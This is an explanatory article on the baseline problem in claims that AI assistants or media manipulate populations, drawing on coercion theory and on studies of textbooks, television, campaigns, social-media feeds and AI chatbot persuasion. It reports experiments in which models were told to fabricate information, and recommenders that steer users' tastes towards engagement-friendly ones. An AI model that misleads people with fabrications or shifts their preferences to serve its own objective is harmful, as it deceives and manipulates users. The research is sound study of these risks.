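# Endogenous preferences and the baseline problem for claims of collective manipulation

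## What a claim of mass manipulation is compared with

A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes that guides what a person chooses. It can be a taste (tea over coffee), a political attitude (lower taxes over better buses) or a value. Economists and democratic theorists usually judge a market, law or government by how well it satisfies people's preferences. This is a problem when preferences are endogenous, meaning that the institutions, options or messages being judged have partly produced them. For example, a headteacher who has taught her pupils to love Latin cannot cite that love as independent evidence that she teaches the right things.

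The same problem affects the complaint that someone has manipulated a whole population. Critics now make this complaint about AI assistants and recommender systems, as earlier critics did about advertising and the press. Here, influence means any effect on what people prefer, whether or not it is wrong. Manipulation is influence that is wrong, or presumed wrong, because of how it works on people. Collective manipulation is manipulation claimed of a population or an electorate rather than one person.

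Anyone who claims that mass manipulation has occurred has to compare the actual influence with a baseline. The baseline may be a state of affairs (what people wanted last year), a way of forming preferences (calm discussion with the facts available) or a distribution of influence (twenty newspapers instead of one). The baseline problem is that no baseline is free of influence, and each one needs its own justification.

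### An invented country

In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, most people consult the same AI assistant. Over two years, support for road pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads, rises from 40% to 46%. Pollsters also find 43% support in a similar group without the assistant, 41% among users of a different assistant built to give both sides equal space, and 50% among people who received full information and time to reflect. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each group is otherwise representative of the country, which real groups seldom are.

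| Baseline for the 46% | Support there | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same country two years earlier | 40% | +6 points |
| A similar group without the assistant | 43% | +3 points |
| Users of an assistant that gives both sides equal space | 41% | +5 points |
| People with full information and time to reflect | 50% | −4 points |

One percentage point is 100,000 adults, so a critic could accuse the company behind the assistant of a net shift of 600,000, 300,000 or 500,000 people towards road pricing, depending on the baseline. If she used the well-informed group as the baseline, she would have to accuse the company of shifting people away from road pricing, since the country now supports it less than informed people do. A bigger sample would not settle which difference is "the" effect. The four rows correspond to four different questions, and the critic has to say which one she is asking.

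### What each definition of manipulation assumes

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and their definitions imply different baselines. The political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation in 1980 as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of the target. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) explains that the putative will is the decision the target would have made without the manipulation. This baseline is counterfactual, and in the road-pricing case the natural stand-in for it is the 43% group. The three-point gap still wouldn't prove manipulation on Goodin's definition, which also requires deception.

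Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, the "covert subversion" of another person's power to decide. The influence has to work in a way that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried. A claim of manipulation in this sense compares hidden influence with the same influence exercised openly. None of the four figures measures the effect of open influence, which would require a fifth group whose members use the same assistant and know which way it leans. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that on this view the manipulation disappears once the target spots it. His example is a woman who works in online marketing and sees baby advertisements as she nears thirty. She knows exactly why she sees them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If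 Klenk is right that she is being manipulated, a company could not clear itself by publishing a notice about its assistant's leanings.

Noggle's own definitions compare the victim with an ideal. In his 1996 account, as Jongepier and Klenk report in *Online manipulation* (2022), a manipulator intends the victim to violate some norm that governs belief, desire or emotion. In his 2020 version, manipulation is the attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state. The baseline is therefore what a person ought to believe, want or feel, regardless of what she would otherwise have believed. Noggle can then distinguish a campaign that stirs a healthy fear of smoking from one that stirs hatred of immigrants, but only if he has a view about how much fear or anger a thing deserves. James Fishkin, a theorist of deliberative democracy, asks instead whether the person would accept the change in her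 views if she thought about it under "good conditions". The 50% group is an attempt to find out by experiment, and any dispute about which conditions are good applies to it too.

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for it. Klenk says the relevant counterfactual compares methods by how apt they are to reveal reasons, and does not concern whether the target would have acted differently without the influence. So on his definition a company could manipulate people without changing support at all, or shift support by six points without manipulating anyone. The assistant that gives both sides equal space is an imperfect model of careful influence, because equal space hides the difference if the reasons for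 road pricing are much better or much worse than the reasons against it. Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and thinks it is often permissible, for instance between parents and young children.

These definitions came from cases with one manipulator and one victim, and they are harder to apply to a population because many of them refer to what the manipulator believes or intends. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, and asks whose opinion of its reasons should count. According to Jongepier and Klenk, theorists almost always require some intention on the manipulator's part, although the philosopher Kate Manne allows for unwitting manipulation. Suppose the assistant's lean towards road pricing is an accident of its training that no employee noticed. On the majority view there has been no manipulation, whatever the baseline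 and however large the difference from it. A critic who has defended her baseline may therefore still not have shown that manipulation occurred.

### Threats, offers and the debate on coercion

Philosophers who study coercion faced the same problem decades earlier. Their debate starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has influenced almost all analytic work on coercion since. Most theorists hold that threats coerce and offers do not. Yet a threat and an offer can both have the logical form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". For example, a robber and a drug company selling a cure could both say "Your money or your life".

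A proposal to Q is a threat if refusing it leaves her worse off than she would have been without the proposal, and an offer if it doesn't. A robber who demands a pedestrian's purse or her life threatens her, because she would normally keep both. Someone who proposes to sell a patient a drug makes her an offer, because if she declines, she is as ill as she was before.

Nozick called the point of comparison the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Those words can refer to what is likely to happen or to what morally should happen, and he saw that the two can differ. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that the owner is making an offer relative to the statistical baseline, the course of events one would normally predict, because he proposes something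 better than the usual beating, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, the course of events morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all.

Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so the owner's proposal is a threat. Nozick also imagined a drug supplier who normally sells an addict his dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* notes that in this case Nozick gave the normal course of events precedence over the moral baseline.

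Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard treatment, made the moral baseline central. On his test, a proposal is a threat if the proposer will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, which often means violating her rights. The threat is coercive if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The test gets the slave case right, but critics in Kiener's survey complain that it is circular. People want to call an act coercive to explain why it is wrong, but on a moralised definition they must already know that it is wrong before they can call it coercive.

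Even a factual baseline has to be chosen, because there are several. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this case, which appears in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), against Nozick's reliance on the normal course of events. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone there from building a boat. The pittance improves on the worker's present situation, but Zimmerman thought the fair comparison was with the situation she would be in if the employer had not interfered.

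In the road pricing example, the 40% figure is a baseline of the usual course, and it has the same weakness as in the slave case. If a state broadcaster has misled the citizens for thirty years, an assistant that repeats the broadcaster's line may change nobody's mind, so a comparison with the past will show no effect. The 43% figure resembles Zimmerman's baseline because it excludes one party's interference and keeps everything else the same. The 50% figure comes closer to a moral baseline if one thinks that citizens are owed good information.

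Nozick's tie-breaker, however, does not work in the road-pricing case. The slave's preference can decide between the baselines because nobody doubts that he dislikes beatings, but here the preferences themselves are in dispute. People whom the assistant has won over may say that they prefer the present state of opinion and are glad to have lost their old view, while people who listened to a rival source may say the opposite. If the recipients choose the baseline, the influence under investigation helps pick the standard for judging it.

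### The baseline problem

The argument so far can be put in four steps.

1. Everyone's preferences have social causes, such as upbringing, schooling, prices, news and friends.
2. To say that someone has manipulated a population is to compare people's preferences, or the way they came to have them, with some alternative.
3. Every alternative also contains social causes, so no alternative is free of influence.
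4. Whoever makes the claim must therefore choose among alternatives that all involve influence, and must defend the choice.

The premise about social causes is weaker than it may sound. It allows for other causes of what people want, such as thirst, which makes people want water without any advertisement, and it leaves open how much schools, media or AI systems contribute. The premise is hard to deny for attitudes to road pricing, which nobody is born with. Members of the 43% group have no assistant, but they still read newspapers and talk to colleagues who use one. Somebody chose what information the 50% group received and how long its members had to reflect.

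A manipulation claim that focuses on the influencer's conduct or power, rather than on people's opinions, still makes a comparison that needs a defence. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* draws a similar distinction in the coercion debate. Accounts that explain coercion by the change in the victim's situation typically posit a baseline, but a theorist can also look at what the coercer does and the power he does it with. Klenk's definition of manipulation likewise looks at the influencer. But calling influence careless compares it with careful influence, and objecting to one company's power over opinion compares it with some less unequal arrangement.

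A statistician can measure the assistant's effect without comparing it to a world free of influence, by holding everything else fixed. But this measures only influence, which good teachers and honest newspapers also have. A critic who says the influence was wrong also needs a reason why people should have had the preferences, or the process, that she uses as her baseline.

One of three possible conclusions is that nothing counts as collective manipulation, because everyone is always under some influence and there is no neutral point from which people could be led away. Defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how choices appear, such as putting healthy food at the front of a canteen) similarly argue that people are already bombarded with comparable influences. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded train jostle one another all the time, but this doesn't entitle anyone to deliberately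 jostle a passenger to where he wants her. He makes a related point against the political scientist William Riker, who excused a club chairman for arranging the order of a series of votes to get his own way, on the ground that no neutral order existed. The excuse looks worse when Riker extends it to electoral districts, because the lack of a uniquely correct map does not make every map equally legitimate. These replies show that the lack of a neutral baseline doesn't rule out manipulation, but they don't supply a baseline.

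The opposite conclusion is that all influence on a population is manipulation. This view also has a precedent in coercion theory. The lawyer Robert Hale argued in 1923 that markets are coercive throughout, because the state enforces property rights and these restrict what non-owners can do. Zwolinski replies in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) that by the same logic a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it, and that a concept which applies everywhere "cannot pick out the arrangements worth criticizing". A critic who calls all influence manipulation has the same difficulty. She would have to say that the people who gave the 50% group its full information manipulated it too, so the charge would no longer single out the assistant.

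Some comparison may still be defensible. Zwolinski proposes identifying coercion factually, as a restriction of options by institutionally backed power, and then judging by degrees how much it matters. He finds coercion worrying in a company town but mostly not in a competitive market with a decent safety net. Wertheimer, although he favored moral baselines, also thought that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what the claim is about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. In the road pricing case, a citizen who complains that the assistant changed the result of a referendum would then use the 43% group as the baseline, and one who complains that it kept voters ignorant would use the 50% group. Both could be right, even though one thinks the assistant produced too much support for road pricing and the other thinks it left support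 too low.

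## How far schools, media, campaigns and AI systems move preferences

The baseline problem assumes only that institutions have some effect on what people want, but the size of the effect matters. If schools, television and campaigns hardly moved anyone, a critic of AI could treat a world without the assistant as nearly free of influence, and the 43% group in the road-pricing example would be the baseline almost by default. If these institutions move people a good deal, they have already influenced the 43% group too.

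Economists and political scientists nearly always estimate these effects by comparing two groups of people, and the baseline is usually a control group. People in the control groups were influenced too, because they read the previous textbook, watched other channels or chatted with a bot about something else. The meaning of a result depends on which of these they did.

### Beliefs, attitudes and lasting preferences

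An influence can change a person's beliefs, attitudes or lasting preferences, which surveys tend not to distinguish. A belief is a view of the facts, for example that road pricing cuts traffic. An attitude is a stance for or against something at the moment someone asks. A lasting preference still guides a person's choices months or years later, without prompting. One can easily change without the others. A driver can learn that road pricing cuts traffic and still oppose it, or tell a researcher after a friendly conversation that she supports it and later vote against it.

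*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences change and sorts them into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Wants can change with hunger or the time of day, while values change slowly, partly as new generations replace old ones. Kanwal and Tran also stress that people often construct a preference when asked about it, so the wording and order of questions affect the answer. Most of the experiments below record survey answers within minutes or weeks, so they mainly show changes of attitude. Only a few provide evidence about lasting preferences.

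### Schools and regimes

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government replaced the politics textbooks in its senior high schools, a few provinces at a time. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had studied the new books and some the old ones. Simply comparing the two groups would have mixed the effect of the books with the effects of age and home province. Because provinces switched in different years, the researchers could instead check whether neighbouring year groups from the same province began to differ just when the new books arrived there.

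Students who had used the new books held different views about democracy from those who had not, thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. Government documents had described roughly these changes as the aim of the reform. The reform did not achieve all its aims, and the evidence that it also changed behaviour was mixed. The students gave their answers after they had left school, so they were not just repeating what they had memorised for an exam.

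The control group here consists of students who had read the old politics textbooks, which the same state had approved. The study measures the gap between two official curricula. It can't show what the students would have thought with no political education, or with books from an independent publisher, and the total effect of Chinese schooling on political attitudes could be far larger than the effect of swapping one book for another. Peking University students are also among the best exam-takers in the country, and may have absorbed their textbooks more thoroughly than most pupils do. (Whether a state may shape its pupils in this way is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

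*Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) examines how decades of division affected Germans' political preferences. It uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, which in 1997 and 2002 asked people how far the state should be responsible for the financial security of groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did, and the gap was widest among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism. The gap was closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

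This is about as close as the literature comes to showing that an institution changed lasting preferences, since the East German state had been gone for seven years at the first survey and twelve at the second. The comparison relies on the two halves of the country having been similar before the division. Migration may also bias it, because around three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they probably liked the state less than those who stayed.

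Even with perfect data, there would be a further difficulty, because the control group is West Germans, who had spent the same forty years with a different economy, different schools and a great deal of advertising. One can describe the gap as the amount by which communism made East Germans favour the state, or as the amount by which the Federal Republic made West Germans favour self-reliance. The gap is the same size either way, so it measures communism's influence only if we assume that West Germany is the normal case.

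### Television

The Brazilian network Rede Globo reached different parts of the country in different years, and its soap operas showed families much smaller than real Brazilian ones. In the sample studied by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had only one. *Soap Operas and Fertility* uses census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare women in areas that already received Globo with women in areas that did not yet. A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about half a percentage point lower in areas with the signal, a reduction of roughly 5% relative to the average rate. Poorer women responded most, as did women in the middle and later years of childbearing.

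The soap operas themselves seem to have mattered, not just the arrival of television, because parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name their babies after characters from that year's programmes. The study is also unusual in this literature because it measures a serious decision, having a child, rather than survey answers. But the decision doesn't show what changed in viewers' minds. Some may have come to want fewer children. Others may have wanted fewer all along and learned from the programmes that small families were possible and respectable, which would be a change in their beliefs rather than their preferences. Women in the control group were also hearing about family size, from priests, mothers and neighbours, most of whom presumably had firm views about it.

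The conservative channel Fox News started in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies had added it in about 20% of US towns. After allowing for other differences between towns, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) found that which towns received it seemed largely a matter of chance. In *The Fox News Effect*, they compared 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in the towns with Fox.

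DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by about half a percentage point in the towns that carried it. Most people in those towns didn't watch the channel, and the estimated effect on those who did was larger. Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one counts the audience. Someone who claims that a medium manipulated "the country" needs the first kind of figure, and someone who claims that it manipulated its audience needs the second. Both figures come from a comparison with towns that had the older cable channels and network news but not Fox, and some conservatives would have called the news in those towns slanted.

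### Campaigns

Election campaigns try hard to change minds, but have surprisingly little effect. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments in which US campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, for example by post, by telephone or on the doorstep. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. It was also zero in nine further experiments they ran themselves.

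There were two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in identifying voters who might object to them. Campaigns also had an effect when they contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but that effect faded. Citing Kalla and Broockman's work, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

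These experiments measure what one more leaflet or visit adds, not the total effect of campaigning. The control group consists of voters whom one campaign left alone in the middle of a general election. These voters still saw the news, heard from the other party and knew which party each candidate belonged to. Decades of campaigning could have a large effect on what voters want even if one more leaflet has none.

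### Feeds, switched on and switched off

Social media feeds allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change one setting and leave the rest of a person's life alone. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, ran an experiment with more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They randomly moved some users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change over three months.

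The experiment measured what happens when people stop using a feed algorithm. Everyone in the study had already been using the algorithm, and the control group kept using it. The results therefore don't show the effect of introducing the algorithm, though for a few years they looked like good evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both turning the algorithmic feed on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study had 4,965 people who finished. About three quarters had been using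 the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Within each of these two groups, the people assigned to the feed they already used served as the control.

Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of attitudes to policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). It made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's President Zelensky. Among users who started on the algorithm, switching it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

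The researchers found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm had shown users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those accounts. Because switching the algorithm off doesn't undo follows, these users would have kept seeing the posts in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people whom the researchers had moved onto the algorithm contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

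Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and keener on news. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how much they like to be in control. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unmoved, but the sample was too small to say much about subgroups. The study also covered only one platform during one summer, and a platform can change its algorithm mid-study without telling the researchers.

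Even so, the two results make it hard to treat either feed as neutral. If a critic takes the chronological feed as the baseline, a long-standing user may be seeing posts from accounts that the algorithm introduced to her, so the baseline may already contain the influence the critic wants to measure. News organisations also supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11% in the algorithmic ones, and nobody has shown that either share is the correct one. If a defender of X instead takes the algorithmic feed as the baseline because it is the default, he can cite the experiment in which people left it and report that it has no effect.

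The same mistake is possible in the invented country. If a researcher took the assistant away from its users for two months and their support for road pricing stayed at 46%, the company would be wrong to conclude that the assistant had never changed anyone's views. People may keep opinions, friends and reading habits that they acquired through it. To measure the effect of its arrival, the researcher would need to compare users with people who never had it, and those people become scarcer and less typical as more people use it.

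Studies of what feeds do to people get different answers partly because they compare different things. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and hostility to the other party, and reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, although replacing the whole algorithm with a chronological feed had not. Other studies compare a platform with no platform at all, such as a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

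### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbot experiments usually compare people who have just argued with a machine with people who have not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults through a website that pays people to take part in research. Most of them talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

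The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than plain information.

Some participants read a 200-word argument by the same AI instead of talking to it. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than reading its message did, which implies that the message moved them about seven points and the conversation about ten. A critic of AI conversation can therefore say that it shifts opinion by about ten points compared with no message, or by about three compared with a written one.

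In a study that Hause Lin and colleagues published in Nature, also in 2025, each conversation promoted a candidate. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 US citizens said whether they were likely to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a bot randomly assigned to promote one of them. This design doesn't need an untreated control group, because people who heard the case for Trump can be compared with people who heard the case for Harris. According to Vargiu and Nai, support for the candidate the bot promoted rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than the average political advertisement achieves. The bot had little effect on people who already supported its candidate. Effects were larger outside the presidential race, reaching double figures in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalising psychedelic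 drugs.

Opinions of a US presidential candidate are harder to change than opinions on a policy that most people have never thought about, which probably explains much of the gap between 2 or 3 points and 9.4. This also fits the X study, where opinions on issues moved but party loyalty did not. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of that study's researchers works, suggests that deep political identities may need longer than a few weeks to shift.

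The third study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*), compared AI with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, fundraising canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The human and AI persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

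In the table below, the influence stays almost the same while the comparison group changes. The two rows on coaching and slowing come from a separate experiment within the study.

| What the AI's effect is compared with | AI's lead, in points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| A chat with ChatGPT on a non-political topic | about 13 |
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
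| The best performers from the tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same AI, slowed to human speed and message length | 4.2 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

Untrained members of the public, paid £12 an hour, moved people 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did, which was over a third of the AI's effect. The AI's lead over the experts seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

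A final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Relative to a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects were measured on the same day. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month, and in the study by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained. In the longest follow-up so far, from September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from their contest between AI and experts. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4,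 which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after four and a half months. The follow-up was not preregistered, and not everyone came back, although similar shares of the AI and human groups did.

One conversation with a very persuasive AI system changed participants' attitudes, but most of the change faded. The remaining 1.9 points might be the beginning of a lasting preference or just a belief, such as a fact about housing costs that participants still remember. The survey can't distinguish between the two.

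### AI and the older influences

The studies support the premise that institutions shape what people want, but only on some matters, over some periods and by some means. A school reform shifted political attitudes in the direction its designers chose, though not on every point. Forty years under a different regime left a difference in preferences that persisted after the regime ended. Campaign contact close to an election did almost nothing, and party loyalty held up through seven weeks of exposure to an algorithm.

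The effect of AI can't be ranked directly against the others because the units don't match. The effect of Fox News is measured in vote shares, Globo's in births, X's in standard deviations and the chatbots' in points on an agreement scale. A rise of two points in average agreement could mean that everybody warmed slightly to a policy or that a few people changed their minds completely. It isn't the same as two more voters in every hundred, which is what the road-pricing figures measure.

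The fairest comparison is between AI and the human persuaders in the 2026 study, because they faced the same kind of audience on the same issues and scale. On the day of the conversation, AI moved people nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did. After several months, its lead over all the human persuaders together was 1.5 points. The comparison with advertising also favours AI, but it is less exact, because a participant in a paid study who spends a quarter of an hour arguing about one policy gives it far more attention than someone gives an advertisement they half-watch during the news.

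Researchers disagree about whether results like these overstate or understate effects outside the laboratory. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the measured effects are probably conservative, because people use these systems continually in daily life and the experiments involved one short exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the opposite in their 2026 paper, because few people would sit through a 14-minute political conversation unless paid. They add that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness.

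The total influence of anything depends on how often people encounter it, how far each encounter moves them and how much of the change lasts. AI is very effective per encounter. It may also come to reach people often, because hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, although most of those chatbots are not instructed to win an argument. There is little evidence on how long the effects last, and no experiment has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether each fades before the next. Chinese pupils studied politics from the same set of books for years, and an East German adult might have lived under one government for four decades, but nobody has yet measured the effect of using one assistant for ten years.

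The effect of AI persuasion also depends on what it replaces. An assistant that talks to a voter adds about six points on the day if the voter would otherwise have opened the door to a canvasser, and about thirteen if the voter would otherwise have heard nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues say that estimating AI's net effect on society will first require research on how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion.

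### Why a large effect need not be manipulation

A large effect is sometimes a sign of manipulation, but it may mean only that people lacked an important piece of information. If a ten-minute chat changed nearly everybody's vote, we would want to know how. But a sign truthfully warning that the bridge ahead has collapsed changes nearly every driver's route without manipulating anyone.

Small effects don't rule out manipulation. Noggle's 2020 definition treats manipulation as an attempt, so a party that tries to mislead a million voters with forged letters counts as manipulating them even if it persuades none. Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero is therefore little evidence of whether campaigns behave well.

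Duration fails as a test of manipulation for similar reasons. If lasting influence were a mark of it, teaching a child to read would look more manipulative than an advertisement she forgets by the evening. Persistence may offer a clue about how people changed their minds, since attitudes adopted without much thought tend to fade sooner. In the 2026 follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, so there is no sign that the AI relied more on people not thinking carefully. But persistence doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone can think hard about a false claim and remember it for years.

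The chatbot experiments give direct evidence that the size of a persuasive effect need not depend on honesty. In the 2025 study, researchers told one version of a model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. In the 2026 study, true and false claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to whether the partner's claims were wrong. So two assistants could each raise support for road pricing by three points, one with accurate information about traffic and the other with fabrications, and an experiment that recorded only opinions would not distinguish them.

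An experiment has to record what people heard, as well as how far their views moved, to show whether they were manipulated or properly persuaded. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an automated fact-checker and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professionals. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI moved people by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4, and 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, against 16.0%. Most of the extra persuasion came from making more claims. Fabrication didn't seem to cause it, though accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. The share of inaccurate claims is better evidence of whether an assistant treated someone properly than the size of its effect.

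## Comparing with what people would have wanted without the system

Many complaints about mass manipulation are about what people would otherwise have wanted, and we can't learn that by counting false claims. A father who says his son would never have believed such things without a certain app is using a counterfactual baseline, like the 43% group in the road-pricing example.

Computer scientists have worked out this comparison in the most detail, because training a recommender system not to manipulate its users requires turning "what they would have wanted otherwise" into numbers. Two papers led by Micah Carroll of the University of California, Berkeley, try to do this, and the later one explains why the numbers can't settle the matter.

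### A random feed as the world without a feed

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from a problem with recommenders that maximise engagement over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more videos cater to them or because people with strong tastes click more. A recommender that plans ahead can therefore get more engagement by moving a user towards an easy taste than by serving the taste she has, even if nobody at the company intends this.

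The 2022 paper lists a few "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that seem unlikely to be a problem, and flags any recommender that takes users far from them. It doesn't try to define a bad shift. The simplest safe shift is no shift, so that users keep their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, because people change their minds all the time and a system that froze everyone's tastes would be objectionable too.

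The researchers' other candidate baseline is the natural preference shift, the change one would expect without the system. Ideally, this would be how a user's tastes would develop if she knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers substitute a recommender that shows random items. A random recommender doesn't optimize for anything, so it at least removes the system's agency from the comparison.

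They then need a distance between the preferences a user develops under the real recommender and the safe ones. They describe a user's preferences at step $t$ by a list of numbers $u_t$, and the item she picks by another list $x_t$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value she gets from the item. For a recommender that follows the policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing what to show), the distance is

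$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\pi} \;-\; x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The formula scores each item the user picked twice, once by the tastes she actually developed and once by the tastes she would have had under the safe shift, and adds up the differences.

Suppose a user's tastes cover only gardening and motor racing. Under the recommender she ends up at 0 for gardening and 1 for racing, while under random recommendations she would have been at 0.8 and 0.3. She picks a racing video, which is worth 1 to her instead of 0.3, so this step adds 0.7 to the distance. Her lost interest in gardening adds nothing, because she picked no gardening video. A change in taste counts only if it affects how the user values the items she picks, so a recommender could erase an interest completely without increasing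 the distance, provided the user never picks anything related to it.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, representing their preferences as directions on a circle. The simulated users became more predictable in two regions of the circle, which gave a recommender an incentive to steer them there. The table below gives the total scores for four recommenders, averaged over 1,000 runs. A "short-sighted" recommender maximises only the next step, and a "long-horizon" one plans ahead. The penalised versions had to maximise the sum of all three columns.

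| Recommender | Engagement, by the user's current tastes | Same items, by initial tastes | Same items, by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

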